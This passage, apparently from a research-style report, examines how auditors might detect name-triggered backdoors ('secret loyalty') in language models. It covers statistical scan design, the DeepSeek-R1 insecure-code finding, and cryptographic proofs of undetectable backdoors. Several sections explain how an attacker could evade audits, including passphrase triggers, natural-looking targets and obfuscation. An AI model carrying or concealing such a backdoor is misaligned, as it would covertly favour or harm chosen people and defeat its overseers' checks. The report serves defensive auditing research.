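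The scanner may still measure the wrong thing. An auditor who measured only warmth would have missed DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for clients in Tibet. Using several measures reduces this risk but multiplies the number of tests, and therefore the number of false alarms.

### Fifty names by chance

Suppose that an auditor tests a million names for hostile answers, with 150 prompts each. A clean model gives a hostile answer 3% of the time whatever the name, which is the highest rate that Hughes and colleagues found in their entity-steering models on prompts without the target. The auditor flags any name with a rate of 10% or more, which means at least 15 hostile answers. The probability that a harmless name reaches 15 is

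$$P(X\ge 15)=\sum_{k=15}^{150}\binom{150}{k}\,0.03^{k}\,0.97^{150-k}\approx 5.1\times10^{-5}$$

That is about one name in 20,000, or about 51 in a million. If a scan of a million names also catches the model's one planted target, the auditor has 52 names and nothing to show which one was planted.

Raising the threshold to account for the number of tests removes these false alarms. If the auditor requires 20 hostile answers instead of 15, the chance of flagging even one harmless name in the million is only 3%. But the scan would then usually miss a real backdoor that produces hostility 10% of the time. It is better to set a low threshold first, then retest the flagged names on new prompts.

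| Rule | Harmless names flagged, on average | Chance of catching a 10% backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 150 | 51 | 54% |
| 20 of 150 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 10 of 150, then 60 of 1,000 new prompts | 0.01 | 94% |

In the last row, about 15,500 names reach the retest, which adds 15.5 million answers to the original 150 million. The retest has to use only new answers. The auditor picked these names because they did badly in the first round, so their first-round scores exaggerate how unusual they are.

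### Differences that survive a retest

A clean model doesn't treat every name alike, though all of this assumes it does. Suppose one name in a hundred, such as a dictator, a disgraced executive or a company known for a disaster, naturally draws hostile answers 10% of the time. That is 10,000 names, and about 9,400 of them would pass both rounds. Running more prompts doesn't help, because the differences are real and a longer test only measures them more precisely.

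For single words, Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by blacklisting tokens that naturally favour a label. An auditor can't exclude every famous name, but can compare each one with similar names. Anders Pell, the invented rival whom the model belittles, should be compared with politicians of the same party, sex and region who get about as much press coverage. Suppose that answers about these peers are hostile 6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and answers about Pell are hostile 13% of the time. He is then 3.5 standard deviations above his peers. That looks convincing if he is the only politician tested, but in a scan of a million names, about 230 would be that far above their peers by chance if the scores follow a normal curve.

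Lamerton and Roger's test with other politicians in their target's place worked on the same principle. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, show why the comparison should be with other names and not just with a prompt that names nobody. They asked models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, first with no party named and then with each party in turn as the proposer. For party *x* and *n* motions, their index is

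$$\text{EBI}(x)=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R(x,i)-R(-,i)\big)$$

*R* is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, and the dash means that the prompt named no party. Most models became less supportive when the proposer was a right-wing party, but Llama2-7B became more supportive of motions from every Spanish party. If a scanner compared one of those parties only with the prompt that named no party, it would look like the beneficiary of a backdoor, even though it would look ordinary next to the other parties.

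Some names have no peers. Nobody is comparable to a sitting US president, and few companies are comparable to Google. For these the auditor needs a clean control, and for everyone else a control makes the comparison stronger. If *r* is the rate of hostile answers, the quantity of interest is

$$D=\big(r_{\text{suspect}}(\text{Pell})-r_{\text{suspect}}(\text{peers})\big)-\big(r_{\text{control}}(\text{Pell})-r_{\text{control}}(\text{peers})\big)$$

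Suppose the control's answers are hostile 9% of the time for Pell and 5% for his peers, perhaps because of a lawsuit that the newspapers covered. The gap between Pell and his peers in the suspect model is seven points, so four of those points are ordinary and *D* is three points. Detecting a three-point difference reliably takes about 1,700 answers about Pell from each model, even if the auditor already knows the peers' rates precisely. This is practical for a shortlist but not for a million names.

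The formula includes peers because legitimate changes to a model affect many names at once. Elbouanani and colleagues found that gaps between names were smaller after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and larger in bigger models. Without the peers, an auditor could mistake either effect for tampering.

The control also has to be closely related to the suspect model. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares how models from several regions describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements differed between regions, and the same model's judgements also differed between languages. A model from another region, or one tested in another language, is therefore a poor control. The obvious control for a fine-tuned open model is its base model, but if the attacker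 poisoned the base model, both will have the same slant and *D* will be near zero. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has no clean model, which is realistic for a new model from an unfamiliar company but probably too pessimistic for most fine-tunes.

The model that scores the answers can add its own bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided using language models as judges partly because such judges bring biases into the scan. Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment shows how that could happen, since one of its tasks was deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative about the person it names. If a judge rates the same lukewarm paragraph as more negative when it is about Trump, the suspect model will look hostile to him. The auditor can reduce this bias by replacing the name with a placeholder before the judge scores the answer, though other details, such as having founded SpaceX,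 can still identify the person.

An auditor with the weights might also be able to cancel out known differences. Karvonen and Marks found the direction *u* in a model's internal activity that separates prompts about Black and white people, and did the same for gender. They then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. It lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. If a scan found a difference between two governors and this edit removed it, the difference was probably due to race or gender. A difference that remained would need another explanation. Karvonen and Marks did not try the edit on backdoored models, and an attacker's link to one person's name might partly lie along the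 same direction as race or gender.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to make these judgements about a real model. The rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% for a client in Tibet is weaker evidence than it seems.

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of 121 variants of the prompt. If the baseline also used 250 answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so 121 variants would produce three or four such gaps in a model with no bias. The true number is probably lower because every variant used the same 50 coding tasks. However, CrowdStrike describes no correction for the number of variants it tried.

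Other parts of the study are more convincing. The names that stood out (Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong) are all ones that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and such a consistent set is unlikely to arise by chance. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the code, but R1 still refused. The reasoning therefore contained a clue, unlike in the hiring study.

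The Islamic State, which was also on CrowdStrike's list of clients, would make a good matched name because any model is likely to respond to it cautiously. If R1's code for the Islamic State is as insecure as its code for Uyghurs, that would suggest a general reaction to groups it has learned to treat as bad. If only the groups the Chinese Communist Party dislikes get worse code, the cause is more likely to be political training.

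CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It guesses that training R1 in the Party's values had this side effect, and it points to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". It calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. A smaller model that had learned from R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, so one useful test would be to run the same prompts on the model that the smaller one was built from.

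### Can a scan show intent?

Secret loyalty is by definition instilled on purpose, and a scan can't measure intent. Suppose one developer takes money to add a thousand flattering articles about Brandvik to the training data, while another licenses a newspaper archive that happens to contain the same thousand articles. If the rest of the training is identical, the two models are too, and no test of their weights or answers can tell the bribe from the licence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident.

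A scan can still make one explanation more likely than another. Natural slants tend to cover whole groups, such as right-wing politicians or companies from poorer countries. A slant that covers one governor but not her closest allies is harder to explain by news coverage, unless she alone had a scandal. A slant that appears only after an odd phrase is harder still to explain this way, because news coverage wouldn't teach a model to praise Brandvik only after "Quartz ledger:". Comparing models from different developers also helps. The hiring gaps pointed the same way in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, which suggests a common cause, such as similar training, more than a single insider. But an attacker who planted articles on the public web could also affect all four companies' models.

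An attacker who understands this can choose a target for whom a slant would look natural. Models already write warmly about some politicians, so a little extra warmth towards one of them would be hard to tell from the effects of ordinary training. The poisoned examples don't have to be false, as in the example of the cats with hats.

To establish intent, investigators would need records of who added which data, when, and on whose instructions. Even then, there may be more than one answer. Uren (2025) reports CrowdStrike's finding under the headline *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. If CrowdStrike's guess about the cause is right, DeepSeek intended its model to follow the Party's values but didn't intend it to write insecure code for Tibetans.

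## Does theory allow an entity trigger that no scan can find?

When a scan misses a backdoor, a better scan might still find it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can hide a backdoor in some models so well that no scan would find it.

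In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants. If the bank tests the model on thousands of past applications, it will see nothing wrong.

### What the proof covers

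Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* a model from dishonest training. A test *A* examines a model and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{alarm}]-\Pr[A(h)=\text{alarm}]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here *n* measures the size of the secret, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. So if the secret is large enough, any efficient test flags clean and backdoored models about equally often.

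| Auditor's access | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Solving a lattice problem means finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, and solving the planted clique problem means finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

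The black-box result is stronger than the table suggests because part of it also holds against an auditor who can read the weights. The auditor may be able to tell from the weights that someone altered the model, but still can't find an input on which it differs from the original, and so can't see the payload.

Later papers extend the white-box result to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any network whose developer scrambles it before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works. With a further assumption, the result also covers language models. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) calls that kind of obfuscation impractical. The attack in that paper works on ordinary image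 classifiers and lowers their accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a test with unlimited computing power, in deep networks that meet three technical constraints. They also criticise the 2022 work because in one of its white-box constructions an outsider without the key can do better than the attacker. None of these proofs covers a large language model that a company trains and releases in the ordinary way.

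The assumptions behind the backdoor proofs still look sound, though nobody has proved them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve a certain logic problem. OpenAI's AI found the refutation, and the proof checker Lean was used to check it. The backdoor proofs don't depend on that conjecture, and the algorithm in the refutation is no threat in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. In August 2026, three researchers showed that a proposed fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

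### A name is a poor secret

None of these papers analyses a chatbot that favours a governor, so applying their results to names is an inference. The proofs rely on a secret that is too hard to guess, but a name is easy to guess.

If an attacker hides a backdoor perfectly in the weights and its only trigger is the name "Brandvik", an auditor can still run the model on a million names and flag it if any of them produces the payload. This test is feasible and gives different results for the backdoored model and a clean one, so the backdoor doesn't meet the definition of undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues make the general point that a backdoor gives its owner no special power over someone who can search exhaustively, as the auditor does here.

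Goldwasser and colleagues note that their definition also implies triggered inputs make up a vanishing share of ordinary inputs. Questions about a sitting governor do not meet this condition, because voters ask them every day.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on removing backdoors, gives an example in which the trigger is a person's identity. A company supplies the US tax authority with a model that flags suspicious tax returns. The company has secretly built in a list of favoured people, whose returns always pass, and a list of disfavoured people, whom the model usually sends for an audit. According to the paper, the lists would probably be very difficult to detect because the company would obfuscate them.

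Obfuscation hides how a model reaches its answers without changing them. The tax authority knows every taxpayer's name, so it could submit the same return under each one. There is little legitimate reason for a fraud detector to pass a return under one name and flag the same return under another. If the company had keyed its lists to combinations of name and address, the authority could test those too.

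The argument fails if the tester can't recognise the payload. A flipped fraud label is obvious, but a tester might attribute slightly warmer answers about Brandvik to her press coverage.

### Adding a passphrase

An attacker can restore the protection by making the name trigger the backdoor only when a secret phrase is also present. If the phrase is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible phrases. Cryptographers measure secrets in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible guesses. A name from a list of a million has about 20 bits. The phrase has about 156, more than the 128 bits commonly used for encryption keys.

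The table shows how long a search would take at a million answers a second, with one answer per candidate. That rate would need about 20,000 GPUs at the speed assumed for the sweep of a million names.

| What the auditor must guess | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One of a million names | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| A name and one of 100 listed situations | 10⁸ | Under 2 minutes |
| The phrase, when the auditor already knows the name | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³³ years |
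| The name and the phrase | 10⁵³ | 3 × 10³⁹ years |

Real backdoors may be much easier to set off than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some models often responded to any three of a trigger's five tokens. If any three of the ten tokens, in the right order, were enough, about one three-token string in a trillion would work, and the same GPUs would find one in about 12 days. To prevent this, the attacker would have to train the model to ignore fragments.

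The phrase must also be hard to extract from the weights, because an auditor who can extract it does not need to guess it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner often extracted text that the models had memorised. If an attacker plants a ten-token phrase by ordinary poisoning, nobody can guess it, but an auditor may still be able to extract it from the model.

A passphrase also costs the attacker reach, because someone has to insert it, for example into a system prompt.

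### Adding a rare situation

A rare situation can set off the payload without an accomplice, because it occurs by itself. An auditor can therefore also encounter it by replaying enough realistic conversations. Suppose that the model flatters Brandvik in one of every million realistic conversations about her. An auditor who replays three million such conversations has a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. At a tenth of a cent per answer, this costs about $3,000 for one name and $3 billion for a million names.

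This calculation assumes that the auditor has realistic conversations to replay. A company that runs a chatbot has logs of them, but an outside auditor would have to invent them and might never think of the right situation.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Even a secret that nobody can guess has to appear in the input when the attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore studied a defender who examines one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. They define the problem as a game about models that answer yes or no:

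1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original model *f* from a class of models *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *x\** and chooses a backdoored model *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but may differ on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which. The defender can inspect the model fully.

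The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be picked at random after the attacker has chosen the original model. Christiano and colleagues show why with an example, adapted here to governors. If every model in the class flattered exactly one governor, an attacker who knew in advance that the trigger would be Brandvik could start from a model that flatters her and switch to one that flatters another governor chosen at random. The change would be that Brandvik now gets normal treatment. The defender would see a model that flatters some governor and a question about a different one, which is also what an untouched model and a random question would usually look like.

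### Defending by learning

The defender's strategy in the proof is to train several new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect model's answers. The new models vote on the input, and the defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect. This works because most of the samples contain no input on which the backdoor changed the answer. With unlimited computing power, the best confidence that a defender can reach is

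$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class *F* can produce every possible pattern of answers. It determines how many examples it takes to learn a model from the class. Θ means "up to a constant factor".

A class of models is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can build a close copy of any model in it from random examples of that model's answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared random function. For decision trees, the defence only checks how deep into the tree the input goes, which is much faster than learning the tree.

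But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a fast defender can do barely better than a coin toss against Boolean circuits of reasonable size. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from ARC, the research organisation behind the paper, describes these circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Under those assumptions, no fast defence works for every possible network, though networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

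Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is about Brandvik, and that each new model learns from 20,000 conversations, the sample size that the proof suggests for that ε. About 82% of the samples would contain no conversation about her, so the models trained on them wouldn't learn the flattery. A passphrase would be rarer still, so this defence works best against triggers that a sweep can't guess.

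The theorem guarantees little here, however. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the guarantee therefore requires ε to be far below one in seven billion, and Brandvik's share of conversations is 70,000 times that figure. ARC adds that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so the strategy may do better in practice.

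The game also favours the defender because its attacker doesn't choose the trigger, whereas real attackers choose whom to promote. ARC explains that if the attacker did choose it, a defender could in general do no better than chance. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses specific inputs. So does the 2024 paper with the tax example, which also assumes that the attacker has no control over the correct answers. This setup is closer to an entity trigger, since the attacker picks the governor but not the facts about her record.

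### Limits on what poisoning can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, provided the attacker installed the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learned this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same training and get a copy of the rule. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other prompts, the copy is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

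Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

This result doesn't help an auditor who has no examples. A ten-token passphrase is easy to learn from prompts that contain it but impossible to guess without them. If the auditor had hundreds of prompts that set off the Brandvik backdoor, they could read her name in them. The result is more useful for finding an activation condition, such as a user who holds extreme views. After an incident, investigators might collect enough triggered conversations to work out the condition. Kaneko points out that the proof doesn't cover detecting a backdoor, and it excludes attackers who edit the weights directly.

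### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper with the tax example describes a method meant to clean a model without detecting a backdoor. Suppose that a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on some inputs. To add 17 and 25, a user picks a random number, say 8, and asks the program for 17 + 8 and 25 − 8. The user then adds the two results to get 42, and the program is never given the original question. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

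Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical functions, such as linear ones. "Was the toll-road sale a good deal?" has no such structure. Averaging the answers to many rewordings of the question wouldn't help either, because every rewording is still about Brandvik.

For some tasks, a simpler way to keep the trigger from the model is to delete the name. A fraud detector doesn't need the filer's name to judge a tax return, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't need its client's location in Tibet to write secure code. But a question about Brandvik's record makes no sense without her name, so for questions like that the defender has to test the name itself.

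### What this means for an audit

A clean weight scan can't certify a model, because the proofs show that some backdoors leave the weights looking normal. A clean sweep supports the narrower claim that none of the listed names by itself produced the payload above a certain rate in the tested prompts. That claim holds however well the attacker hid the backdoor in the weights.

The proofs also assume that the defender doesn't know the attacker's secret. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who had the key used to construct their undetectable backdoor could easily find the backdoor, and they suggest giving defenders more information about how a model was produced. For an entity trigger, the most useful records would be the training data and a log of who changed it.
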